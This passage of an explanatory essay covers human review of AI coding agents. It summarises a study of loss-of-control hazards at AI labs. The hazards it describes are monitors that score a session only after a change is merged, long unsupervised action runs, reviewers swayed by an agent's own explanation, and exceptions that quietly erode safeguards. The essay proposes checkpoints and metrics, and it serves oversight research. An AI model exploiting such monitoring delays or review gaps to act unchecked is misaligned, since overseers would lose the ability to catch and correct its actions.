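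The study covers one operator and one system, with no comparison group, so it can't show that her software had fewer faults than human-reviewed software. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. Her method probably suits a small system with visible results better than a large migration, where the goal is usually for users to see no difference.

### More actions between checkpoints

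When people control only the start and the release, a long stretch of work in between has no human control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines this stretch in a model of a typical AI laboratory whose agents write code for internal use. The model is based on public documents, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI. The study applies methods that engineers use in aircraft and chemical plants to find hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed.

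In their model, the decision to merge depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and a risk score from a monitoring system. But the monitor examines a session only after it ends, so the score may arrive after the reviewer has merged the change. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute delay at OpenAI as of March 2026.

Delays matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 60 actions in a ten-minute task and 2,880 in an eight-hour one, and in both cases a person might look only at the pull request at the end. A 30-minute delay alone would allow another 180 actions. Carlucci and colleagues say agents most outpace people's ability to intervene in runs of an hour to a day.

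Most of those actions do no harm if they only edit files on a separate branch, since the team can discard the branch. But when an action converts a live database, a review at the pull request comes too late to prevent damage. Long migrations therefore need a human checkpoint before each action that is hard to undo, however many ordinary edits separate those actions.

Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways review could weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. The agent's explanation reaches the reviewer together with the code, so even a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The reviewer's misses would then no longer be independent of the model's, and review would add less than in the earlier calculation. One remedy is for the reviewer to read the original request and the edits first, write down what the change seems to do, and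 only then open the agent's explanation.

Another problem builds up over months, as agents write a growing share of the code, tests and documentation that they read before writing more. Their habits become the standard against which people and other agents judge new work. In a migration, this is a good reason to keep the original program's results as a reference, as Kling did at Ladybird, rather than rely only on tests that an agent has rewritten.

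A new model can also suddenly make a team's monitoring and review rules unsuitable, because the team tuned them to the old one. Small exceptions to the rules accumulate, and pull requests increase while reviewers have no more time than before. Each exception may be sensible, but together they can leave much less protection than the written policy describes.

These hazards are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a laboratory's internal records and say they haven't confirmed that any of them occur in practice. They suggest that developers track measures such as pull requests per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions. Most teams running a large migration could collect these from records they already keep, except for review quality, which somebody would have to assess by rereading a sample.
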